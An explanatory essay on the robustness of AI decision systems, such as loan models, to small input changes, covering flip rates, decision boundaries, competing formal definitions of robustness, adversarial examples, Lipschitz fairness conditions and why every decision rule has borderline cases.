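# Robustness to small input changes: borderline cases and how to judge AI decisions that flip

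## What robustness adds to test accuracy

An AI system that makes decisions takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of answers, such as approve or refuse, or benign or malignant. The system is robust if small changes to the description that should not matter do not change its answer. The usual measure of such systems is accuracy, the share of cases they get right, but a system can be very accurate without being very robust.

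### From an input to a decision

Most decision systems turn the input into a score, then compare the score with a threshold. In lending, for example, *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses monthly income, debt ratio, credit utilization and past delinquencies, among other inputs, to score the risk that a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within two years. A cautious lender sets a stricter threshold than a bolder one, so it may refuse an applicant whom the other would accept on the same score. A system with more than two possible answers usually computes a score for each and picks the highest.

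*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, describes how developers usually measure accuracy. They split their labelled data at random into three parts. They train models on the first, use the second to choose the training settings, and hold the third back until the end. The share of right answers on the held-out part estimates how often the system will be right in future, provided that future cases come from the same source as the old ones. This kind of success is called i.i.d. generalization, for "independent and identically distributed". Each held-out case goes through the system only once, unaltered, so the test doesn't show whether a decision would have changed if, for example, an applicant had rounded a figure differently.

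### Two loan models

Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 held-out applications, and each gets 950 right. The lender then lowers only the stated income in every application by 1% and runs both models again. This changes 2 of Model A's decisions and 140 of Model B's.

A *perturbation* is a change made to an input, like the 1% cut here, and a *flip* is a change of outcome between an input and its perturbed version. The two models have flip rates of 0.2% and 14%, but the lender could not tell them apart from the original test.

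Two equally accurate models can respond very differently to the same small change in input. Suppose both approve applicants who score 0.80 or more, and an applicant who states an income of $40,000 scores 0.83 with each. The *decision boundary* is the set of possible inputs where the answer changes, which here is where the score crosses 0.80. The applicant's *margin*, or how far the winning outcome is ahead, is 0.03 with both models. In Model A, the score changes gradually with income, so lowering the stated income to $39,600 reduces the score only to 0.829. Model B developed steps at round figures during training, so an applicant who states just under $40,000 scores 0.05 less than one who states the full amount. The same change therefore reduces its score to 0.78 and turns the approval into a refusal. Because people often state round incomes, many applicants are right at one of these steps.

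The two margins are equal in score, but the applicant's distance to the decision boundary is about $12,000 of income for Model A, if its score keeps falling at the same rate, and only one dollar for Model B. An applicant is a *borderline case* when a perturbation that ought not to matter can change the outcome, so this applicant is borderline only for Model B. Whether a 1% change in income ought to matter is a judgement about lending, but it is fairly safe to say that it should not where applicants estimate their own overtime.

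The flips also lower Model B's accuracy. If the 1% change doesn't affect who repays, every flip either makes a right decision wrong or a wrong decision right. Model B had only 50 wrong decisions to correct, so at least 90 of its 140 flips made a right decision wrong. On the perturbed applications, it is therefore right between 810 and 910 times in 1,000.

When a model makes more errors, more of its flips can turn wrong answers into right ones and offset the flips that do the reverse. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) gave seven language models rows of data to classify, both in their original form and rewritten with the same content, for example with the columns reordered or the values written out as sentences. For every model, roughly a third or more of the decisions changed under at least one rewrite. Yet the score (Macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged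 over the classes) moved by less than a point for some models and by at most 7 points for others. The flips fell on borderline rows, which the models had got right about as often as wrong.

The margin largely predicts which decisions flip. Zhang, Ye and Zha define it as the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen option and the runner-up. For the models that return a probability for each option, flip rates predicted from the margin alone matched the observed rates across the whole range of margins. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions with reordered options. In comparisons of a question that flipped with one that didn't, the first typically had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time. The paper also cautions that a question never flips if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

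Real credit models show a milder version of the contrast between A and B. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), written by model risk staff at the bank Wells Fargo, compares three models that predict which credit card customers in Taiwan will default. The researchers added random noise to the numeric inputs, typically 5% of each input's spread, and recorded how far the predictions moved. Boosted decision trees did best on the test data but moved the most, by 0.52 on average, while a generalized linear model did worst and moved the least, by 0.42. When the researchers also altered categories such as education, the third model, a neural network, became the most volatile. They measured the predictions before any threshold was applied, so the figures don't show how many customers would have received a different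 decision.

### The discovery of 2013

Modern work on the problem began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, this is the smallest $r$ such that $f(x+r)=l$, with every pixel kept in its permitted range. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label several quite different pictures "ostrich" with changes too slight to see, on average about 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1.

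They named such inputs *adversarial examples*. Networks still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while tuned changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some that the researchers had trained on different data, so the problem was not specific to one training run. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that it persists.

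The lender in the invented example tested a single perturbation, while Szegedy and colleagues searched for the worst one. A system may pass the lender's test and fail the search, so calling a system "robust" is not very informative without specifying how it was tested.

### A definition with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote deal with this by making robustness a relation with blanks to fill in. The *target* is whatever should stay stable, and the *modifier* is whatever changes. The *domain* fixes which changes to the modifier count, and the *tolerance* fixes how much movement in the target is acceptable. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance:

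$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T$$

Here $d_T$ measures the distance between two states of the target. The expression $do(M)=m$ comes from causal inference and means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, rather than finding a case where it already has that value. This matters for loans because two applicants whose incomes differ by 1% probably differ in debts and employment too, whereas the definition compares one application with itself after a change to one figure.

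| Part | Symbol | The loan models |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $T$ | The 1,000 decisions |
| Modifier | $M$ | The stated incomes |
| Domain | $D_M$ | Every income 1% lower |
| Tolerance | $\alpha_T$ | 0.01, if the lender accepts flips in 1% of cases |

If distance is the share of decisions that change, Model A scores 0.002 and passes, while Model B scores 0.14 and fails. Both would fail at a tolerance of zero and pass at 0.15. Freiesleben and Grote let the tolerance depend on the application. A model that supports clinical decisions needs a much lower tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers.

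The domain in the table has one member, so it is easy to check. A lender who wants stability under every change of up to 1%, up or down, has a larger domain, or *perturbation set*, and "for all" then covers every change in it. Model A's 2 flips are no longer enough to show that it passes, because they come from testing only one change.

The choice of target matters just as much. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) adapt the definition so that the target is predictive performance, which must not fall too far when the inputs vary. Model B might meet this definition with a tolerance of five percentage points, because its accuracy could fall only from 95% to 91% on the perturbed applications even though 140 people would have received a different answer. For a lender who cares about treating applicants consistently, the decisions are the better target.

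A model that approves everybody never flips, so by the formula its decisions are perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote accept that robustness is trivial where the modifier has no effect on the target. They also call i.i.d. generalization a necessary condition for robustness, but the formula doesn't require any decision to be correct. It seems better to read them as saying that robustness is only worth examining in a model that already does well on held-out data, which is close to their own explanation. R and colleagues make a related demand that credit models' predictions stay stable under small perturbations and respond to large changes in important inputs.

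### Why generalization does not cover it

Freiesleben and Grote think the term "generalization" cannot replace "robustness". I.i.d. generalization concerns performance in a static environment, while robustness concerns what happens when something changes. They think the term is still needed even if generalization is widened to include accuracy on altered or unfamiliar data, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalization. This wider notion leaves open which data the model must cope with and how large a drop in performance is permissible. It also covers only performance, and one may want individual predictions or explanations to be stable too.

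The first part of that answer is not very strong, since the critic could supply the missing details. The second part is harder to rebut. Accuracy is an average over cases, so it doesn't measure whether a decision flips between two versions of the same case. If 50 right decisions become wrong and 50 wrong ones become right, accuracy stays the same even though 100 people get a different result.

A model's overall accuracy can stay almost the same while its chance of answering individual questions correctly changes more. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long stretches of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose by 0.6 percentage points. After a correction for random variation between runs, its chance of answering a given question correctly changed by 4.9 points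 on average, rising for some questions and falling for others.

Ordinary test accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on altered inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times, varying only the random starting point. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated one. The experiment shows that models with nearly the same accuracy on a standard test can differ much more on altered inputs, although heavy pixelation is not a small change.

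### New populations and repeated runs

Freiesleben and Grote's definition also covers a model's performance on a new population, and many researchers use the word "robustness" for that as well. This is different from stability under small changes. If the lender opens a branch in another country, accuracy may well fall, but no decision can flip because the applicants are new and have no earlier decisions on the same applications.

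Robustness and test accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked image models during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular task. On one dataset, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90%, while accuracy on adversarial examples, images with tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors, peaked early at about 25% and then fell to about 10%. They also fine-tuned models on one style of picture and tested them on others, where performance closely followed ordinary accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had found, across 204 models, that robustness to artificial image changes often carried over little or not at all to naturally different photographs. Models trained against adversarial examples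 did perform better on neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but those frames differ only slightly.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists consistency across repeated runs of the same input separately from robustness. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same application can receive two different answers even when nothing in it changes. The flip rate on identical inputs is the *noise floor*. If Model B had changed 130 decisions on a second run of the same inputs, its 140 flips would be very weak evidence about the effect of income. In experiments by Zhang, Ye and Zha, repeating the same request changed 2–9% of the row decisions of the models with downloadable weights, far fewer than the roughly one third that changed under some rewrite of the table.

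A noise floor of zero doesn't guarantee robustness either. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options, gave the same decision whenever Zhang, Ye and Zha repeated a request. But 23% of its classifications flipped when they listed the options in reverse order.

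## Choosing a definition of robustness

Freiesleben and Grote's four-part definition is a template that researchers fill in differently. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) list six quantities used to measure robustness and observe that researchers have never agreed on which one represents it. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count the worst possible change or a typical one, and which answer to compare the new decision with.

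### The worst change

*Local robustness* concerns a single input. Let $f(x)$ be the answer that system $f$ gives on input $x$, and let $d(x,x')$ be the distance between $x$ and a perturbed version $x'$. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define it in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the system is robust at $x$ up to size $\varepsilon$ if

$$\text{for all } x':\quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

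For the applicant on $40,000, Model A was robust up to almost $12,000 and Model B to less than a dollar.

Like the template, this definition doesn't require the answer to be right. *Robust accuracy* adds that condition. It is the probability that a case $X$ with true answer $Y$ is both answered correctly and safe from flips:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,\varepsilon) = \Pr\big[f(X)=Y \text{ and } f \text{ is robust at } X \text{ up to } \varepsilon\big]$$

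Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0$ and cannot rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 applications right, but changes within $\varepsilon$ could flip 120 of those decisions, its robust accuracy is 83%.

Here, each case is tested against its own worst change. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the worst case as $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} \Pr[f(x+\delta)=y]$, which, read literally, applies the same change $\delta$ to every case. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a system with a threshold of 0.50 correctly refuses an applicant who scores 0.49 and approves one who scores 0.51. Adding 0.02 to both scores flips only the refusal, and subtracting 0.02 from both flips only the approval, so a shared change never flips both decisions. If each score is instead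 moved in the direction that is worst for it, both decisions flip. The lender's test in the invented example used a shared change, since it lowered every income by 1%.

Both quantities depend on a size $\varepsilon$ that somebody has to choose. The *smallest flipping distance* avoids this by measuring how far the nearest input with a different answer is:

$$r(x) = \min\{\,d(x,x') : f(x') \ne f(x)\,\}$$

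This is the margin expressed as a distance. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, set it to zero wherever the system is already wrong. They criticize the two common ways of summarizing it over a test set, because the minimum can change when one case is removed and the mean depends on how many of the chosen cases happen to be close to the boundary. Even a perfect classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to its boundary, so a short distance is not in itself a fault. Giraudon and colleagues therefore propose giving more weight in the average to hard cases, where short distances are normal.

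### The typical change

A measuring instrument doesn't look for the worst error. For perturbations that happen by accident, Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, use the *flip probability*:

$$P_{\text{flip}}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim p_x}\big[f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)\big]$$

The distribution $p_x$ describes which changes are likely for this input. The subscript shows that the noise can depend on the input, as when a temperature sensor is less precise at high temperatures.

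Distance from the decision boundary and the probability of a flip can rank the same cases differently. Suppose one applicant's income is $500 from the boundary and comes from payroll records accurate to within $100. Another applicant's income is $1,000 from the boundary but is an estimate that may be off by up to $2,000 in either direction. The first decision is less robust by distance, but no error in the payroll records can flip it. If all errors within the estimate's range are equally likely, the second decision has a 25% chance of flipping.

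The shape of the boundary also affects how likely a decision is to flip. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt ratio or credit utilization is over its limit, and each figure has an independent error, equally likely to be anything up to 2 percentage points in either direction. An applicant one point under the debt limit and far under the utilization limit has a flip probability of 25%. For an applicant one point under both, it is $1 - 0.75^2$, or about 44%, although the nearest flip is just as far away. Scher and Trügler also found that the two measures can disagree for trained models. They drew 10,000 random perturbations around each test case in two small standard datasets, and ranking the cases by flip probability gave a partly different order from ranking them by distance to the nearest flip.

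Averaging the flip probability over cases gives an expected flip rate for the whole system. Hendrycks and Dietterich estimate it for image classifiers by counting how often the label changes between frames of short sequences in which, for example, a picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. They divide this figure by AlexNet's and call the result the "flip rate", so a value of 0.5 means half as many flips as AlexNet, not flips in half of all cases.

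A middle course is to pass a case if at most a share $\kappa$ of the possible changes would make its answer wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations", and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) treats the worst case as one end of a spectrum. Mu and Lim object that $\kappa$ is one more number to justify. That is true, but demanding zero flips also sets a tolerance, which needs justifying just as much.

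### Three readings of a failure

The other choice is what to compare the system's answer on the perturbed input with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three options in the literature. The system fails under *prediction change* if its answer on the perturbed input differs from its answer on the original input, under *corrupted instance* if it differs from the true answer for the original input, and under *error region* if it differs from the true answer for the perturbed input.

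An example in which each input is a number from 0 to 1 shows how the definitions differ. The true answer is "no" below 0.50 and "yes" from 0.50 upward, and an input can change by up to 0.02 in either direction. An input of 0.49 can therefore move anywhere between 0.47 and 0.51.

A perfect classifier also has its cut at 0.50. It answers "no" at 0.49 and "yes" at 0.51, so its prediction changes, and the new answer is wrong for the original input. But "yes" is the true answer at 0.51, so this is not a failure under the error-region reading.

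A classifier with its cut at 0.52 answers "no" everywhere between 0.47 and 0.51, which matches both its original answer and the true answer at 0.49. But the true answer from 0.50 to 0.51 is "yes", so the classifier fails under the error-region reading. If the cut is at 0.54 and the input is 0.51, the classifier keeps answering "no" under small changes, although the true answer at 0.51 is "yes". This is a failure under corrupted instance but not under prediction change.

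| Reading | Fails if, for some $x'$ in reach | Cut 0.50, input 0.49 | Cut 0.52, input 0.49 | Cut 0.54, input 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \ne f(x)$ | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \ne c(x)$ | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Error region | $f(x') \ne c(x')$ | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The classifier with its cut at 0.52 seems more robust at 0.49 only because its misplaced boundary shifts its borderline cases slightly higher. If inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, the perfect classifier can flip on the 4% of inputs between 0.48 and 0.52, and the other on the 4% between 0.50 and 0.54. Robust accuracy, the share of cases that pass under the corrupted-instance reading, is 96% for both, although one classifier is always right and the other is wrong on 2% of inputs. Only the error-region reading distinguishes them, because under it the perfect classifier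 fails on 0% of inputs and the other fails on 6%.

A flip near the boundary can be correct, depending on why the input changed from 0.49 to 0.51. If a clerk misread the figure, the right answer is still "no", and even the perfect rule would give the wrong answer from the misread figure. If the applicant's circumstances really changed, the right answer is now "yes" and the system should flip. Keeping the old answer would then be *excessive invariance*, which means failing to respond to a change that should have altered the decision. The system receives 0.51 in both cases, so it cannot tell a misread 0.49 from a true 0.51.

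Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region reading because a perfect classifier never fails under it. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, come to the same view, and one of their examples is a rule that depends on whether a count is odd or even. If the true answer is "yes" exactly when an odd number of boxes on a form are ticked, changing any one box changes the true answer, so a perfect classifier fails on every form under the corrupted-instance reading. Widening the permitted changes makes the two readings diverge further. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that once any input can become any other, the best system under the corrupted-instance reading gives every input the same answer, while the best one under the error-region reading is the true rule.

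The gap can be large in the other direction too. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules that approve a form only if certain boxes are ticked. By their formulas, if a system requires 20 boxes and the true rule requires only 2 of them, flipping the system's answer on a random form takes about 10 changes on average, but reaching a form it gets wrong never takes more than 3. The system looks very stable because it rejects nearly every form.

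The error-region definition requires the true answer for every perturbed input, but an ordinary test set has true answers only for the original inputs. The corrupted-instance definition needs only those answers, and the prediction-change definition needs none, so both are much easier to use.

The choice often makes little difference, because the definitions agree when the system is right on the original input and the true answer is the same for every input within the allowed change. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider both conditions nearly true of accurate classifiers under small perturbations. That seems reasonable for photographs, since an invisible change to a picture of a dog leaves it a picture of a dog. It is much less reasonable for a lending rule whose cutoff falls where there are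 many applicants, because the applicants whose decisions are likely to flip are exactly those for whom a small change can alter the true answer.

It is easy to confuse getting the correct label with keeping the same prediction. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness to random noise with a formula for the probability that a perturbed input gets the correct label, then describes it as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. If a system gives the same wrong label to an input and all its perturbed versions, the formula yields 0 and the description yields 1. The formula in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the original prediction.

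### Limiting how fast outcomes change

All these definitions treat a flip as all or nothing. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed a graded alternative in *Fairness Through Awareness*, in which the outcomes of two people may differ only as much as the people do. They wanted to prevent discrimination by ensuring that similar individuals receive similar treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this principle with Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency".

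In their framework, a decision rule $M$ gives each person a probability for each outcome. For every pair of people $x$ and $y$, the rule must satisfy

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y)$$

where $d$ measures how different the two people are for the purpose of this decision, and $D$ measures how different their probabilities are. With only approval and refusal as outcomes, $D$ can simply be the difference between the two chances of approval. Mathematicians call such a limit on sensitivity a *Lipschitz condition*.

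The probabilities are essential. Under a fixed yes-or-no rule, $D$ is 0 when two people get the same outcome and 1 when they get different ones. Suppose there are applicants at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and $d$ is ten times the gap between two applicants, up to a maximum of 1, so that neighbours are 0.1 apart. If the rule refuses the applicant at 0 and approves the one at 1, two neighbours somewhere in between must get different answers. For that pair $D$ is 1, ten times the limit. The only fixed rules that pass in this example give everybody the same answer. Brau and colleagues point out more generally that a classifier with more than one answer jumps at its decision boundary, which a Lipschitz condition rules out.

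A gradual rule can pass. Suppose the chance of approval is zero up to 0.45, then rises evenly to one at 0.55. Neighbours' chances then differ by at most 0.1. The applicant at 0.49 has a 40% chance and the one at 0.51 has a 60% chance, a difference of 0.2, which is exactly what $d$ permits. However, the true rule would refuse the applicant at 0.49, who now gets a loan four times in ten. Passing also doesn't settle whether anyone should decide real applications by lottery.

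Giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the condition, so satisfying it doesn't by itself make a rule useful. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule that minimizes the decision maker's expected loss among those that satisfy it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition by adding a small constant to the permitted difference.

Another option is to limit the sensitivity of the score and keep the threshold. If Model A's score never moves by more than 0.001 for every $400 of income, a margin of 0.03 guarantees that no change in income smaller than $12,000 will flip the decision. Model B's score moves in steps, so it allows no useful guarantee of this kind. Model A's decisions still flip where its score crosses 0.80, but the limit on the score gives a minimum distance between each applicant and that point.

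Dwork and colleagues compare real people with one another. Their condition covers a robustness test, which compares one application with an altered copy, only if $d$ is also defined for applications that nobody has submitted.

The main objection is that somebody has to supply $d$. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks, "What does it mean to be similar?" A lender would have to decide, for example, how many dollars of income equal one late payment. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the measure is among the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organization might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They also point out that lenders already use something like it, credit scores. But a credit score may itself reflect unequal opportunities,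 and a rule that follows it closely would pass the test while reproducing that inequality.

This is a serious difficulty, but other definitions have it too. Local robustness and the smallest flipping distance also use a $d$, and flip probability needs a distribution of changes. A researcher who limits every pixel to the same small change has also judged which images are similar, though less openly.

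### Attackers, noise and like cases

Worst-case definitions are the right ones against an attacker, who can search for a flip that random noise would produce only once in a million tries. Robust accuracy suits an attacker who can make any change up to a known size, and the smallest flipping distance is more informative if larger changes are harder to make or easier to detect. An applicant who inflates a stated income has not become a better risk, so the decision should be compared with the true answer for the original case. Actually paying off a debt is not an attack, and the decision may properly change.

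For random noise, flip probability is usually the better measure. Zhao associates worst-case measures with security, and probabilities with safety and reliability, where keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough. A sensor system would fail a worst-case test over an error that may never occur in its lifetime. If the concern is wrong decisions rather than changed ones, the measure should again compare decisions with the true answer for the original case.

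Training a system to resist attacks often makes it more robust to random noise as well. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 229 image models and found that training against worst-case changes usually improved both kinds of robustness but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Training against random noise preserved more accuracy but protected less against worst-case changes.

A duty to treat like cases alike, by contrast, doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. Scher and Trügler give the example of an insurer whose model has rejected a customer. If the customer objects, the insurer would like to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same result. This claim is about prediction change, and it can be true even if the rejection was a mistake. Dwork and colleagues' condition is better suited to comparisons between customers, provided the insurer can defend its measure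 of similarity.

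## Why every decision rule has borderline cases

An insurer may be able to show that slightly different inputs would not have changed one customer's result. It cannot show this for every possible customer, because any rule that accepts some applications and refuses others has borderline cases. The proof is short and applies equally to a clerk with a rule book and a neural network.

### Halving the gap

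Suppose a lending model refuses an application listing an income of $20,000 and approves an otherwise identical one listing $40,000. If it approves a third identical application listing $30,000, then $20,000 and $30,000 have opposite outcomes. If it refuses, then $30,000 and $40,000 do. Either way, the new pair of incomes is half as far apart as the first.

The same step can be repeated on each new pair, and after 20 steps the gap is less than a millionth of its original size, or about two cents. Nobody's ability to repay a loan depends on two cents, so the model has a borderline case somewhere in that gap.

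Applications that differ in several figures need only a small addition. If $a$ is the refused application and $b$ the approved one, the applications on the straight line between them are

$$x_t = a + t(b-a), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t = 1/2$, every figure is midway between its two values. Halving the range of $t$ works the same way as halving the range of incomes. If the system has more than two possible answers, we only need to check at each step whether its answer is the same as for $a$.

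The argument assumes only that the model gives a definite answer to every application on the line, gives the same answer if asked again, and gives different answers at the two ends. It applies whatever the model's size or training, so a better model can have its boundary in a better place but will still have one. The argument also doesn't show how many boundaries there are. Model B, whose score has steps at round figures, might switch between refusal and approval several times between $20,000 and $40,000, and halving would find only one of the switches.

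### A chain of edits

A similar argument works for text, even though there is no midpoint between two words. A letter of application that the system accepts can be turned into one that it refuses, one word at a time. If this takes 40 edits, at least one of them must flip the answer, because the system accepts the first version and refuses the last. Repeatedly halving the sequence of versions finds such an edit in at most six runs.

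This result is weaker than the one for incomes, because changing a single word can change the facts of the case. If an edit turns "has never missed a payment" into "has often missed a payment", the decision should flip. Versions in the middle of the chain may also be nonsense that no applicant would send. The chain guarantees a borderline case only if the edit that flips the answer should not matter.

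Not every single-word edit should count as acceptable. Enough such edits can turn any letter into any other, so a system whose answer survived all of them would have to give every letter the same answer. But suppose that no series of acceptable rewordings leads from a letter that deserves acceptance to one that deserves refusal. A system could then give one answer to each group of equivalent letters and never flip under an acceptable rewording. Incomes can't be grouped this way, because enough one-cent steps lead from any income to any other.

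### No classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, state the result for classifiers in general. Their starting point is *global robustness*, which demands local robustness at every possible input:

$$\text{for all } x, x':\quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

Unless a classifier on real-valued features gives every input the same answer, some inputs will get a different answer after a change of at most $\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The same is true for features with separate values, such as words and ticked boxes, once $\varepsilon$ is large enough to let one feature change by one step.

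Izza and Marques-Silva infer from the existence of borderline cases that robustness cannot be certified. Their example is a simple classifier trained on five numbers, which answers 0 below about 0.6946 and 1 above it. The training example at 0.7 is safe from any change smaller than 0.0054, so someone who checked only the training examples would conclude that the classifier is robust to changes that small. But at about 0.6946, the slightest change can flip the answer. They make the same complaint about VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, because it takes its test inputs from existing datasets.

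The inference is a sound objection to claims of robustness for all possible inputs, but it doesn't justify rejecting certificates. A certificate concerns one input, so the guarantee at 0.7 holds whatever happens at 0.6946. In the example, every number except the cutoff itself has some distance within which its answer stays the same, but no single distance works for all of them.

The result also assumes that every combination of values can occur. One objection is that real inputs follow a distribution in which those near the boundary may be very rare. Izza and Marques-Silva answer that someone has to estimate this distribution from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that a low probability doesn't rule an input out. That is a fair answer to a demand for absolute guarantees, but it wouldn't apply if some inputs were impossible. If no input in their example could fall between 0.4 and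 0.7, changes smaller than 0.3 could never flip the answer.

### Adding a "no answer" class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, also start from the fact that local robustness cannot hold at every input, but they change the definition. Their classifier can output $\bot$, which means it gives no answer. They call it globally robust if any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other get the same answer, unless at least one of them gets $\bot$. A classifier can do this by outputting $\bot$ on a strip at least $\varepsilon$ wide between any two answers. With a cut at 0.50 and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, for example, it could refuse below 0.48, approve above 0.52 and give no answer in between.

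To build such a classifier from a network with thousands of inputs, Leino and colleagues limit how fast its scores can change. Let $y_i$ be the score for answer $i$, let $j$ be the answer with the highest score, and let $K_i$ be the most that score $i$ can change per unit of distance. The score for "no answer" is

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\{\,y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\}$$

The score for "no answer" is how high the leading score must be to stay ahead when the input changes by a distance of $\varepsilon$, even if the leading score falls and the second-highest score rises as fast as possible. Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3 and each can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the score for "no answer" is $3 + (4 + 4) \times 0.2 = 4.6$, which is below 5, so the network gives its answer. For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it is 5.4, which is above 5, so the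 network gives no answer.

When the network answers, no change of up to $\varepsilon$ can flip the underlying decision. Building the network with $\varepsilon/2$ instead is enough to keep inputs with different answers more than $\varepsilon$ apart. If two inputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart received different answers, their midpoint would be within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the underlying decision there would have to match both answers, which is impossible.

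A network could satisfy the guarantee by never answering, so Leino and colleagues also measure how often their network answers correctly. For 63% of test images of handwritten digits, it gave a correct answer that was guaranteed not to flip under changes with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of up to 1.58.

The halving proof still applies when "no answer" is added to the possible outputs. Somewhere around 0.52, a tiny change turns an approval into "no answer". The definition rules out a direct jump from approval to refusal. This is valuable if someone can look at the unanswered cases, but much less so if "no answer" amounts to a refusal.

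### Why more time does not help

Lamport (1984) showed in *Buridan's Principle* that a physical device may fail to produce any output in time. The name comes from an old puzzle about a donkey that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other.

Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and $A_t(x)$ is the donkey's position at time $t$ if it starts at $x$. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$. Lamport assumes that $A_t(x)$ is continuous in $x$, which means that the position at time $t$ never jumps as the starting point shifts. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between, so for some starting points the donkey is still between the bales at time $t$, even if $t$ is long enough for it to starve. The general form of this result, *Buridan's principle*, is that no device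 can be guaranteed to turn a continuously varying input into one of several separate outcomes within a fixed time.

A device is less likely to remain undecided if it has more time. Suppose its distance from its balance point doubles every second, and it has decided once that distance reaches a metre. If it starts a thousandth of a metre from the balance point, it needs about 10 seconds, and if it starts a millionth of a metre away, it needs about 20. Each extra second halves the range of starting points that leave it undecided, but that range never shrinks to zero.

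Lamport considers two solutions that people often propose. One is a rule for close cases, such as "if you can't tell whether it is safe to cross the railway line, stop". But then the driver has to decide whether he can tell, and this decision has close cases of its own. The other is to add random noise, which would knock the donkey off its balance point. Noise makes it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, but it is as likely to push a donkey towards the balance point as away from it, so the donkey can still starve by accident.

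Engineers met the problem when they designed computers that had to check, before each instruction, whether a signal had arrived from another device. If the signal came at the wrong moment, a wire that should have carried 0 or 5 volts could carry 2.5, which some circuits would read as a 0 and others as a 1. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Designers now allow circuits enough time to settle, which makes indecision much rarer than other faults. Good circuits need only a little extra time, because the chance of indecision falls exponentially as the time allowed increases.

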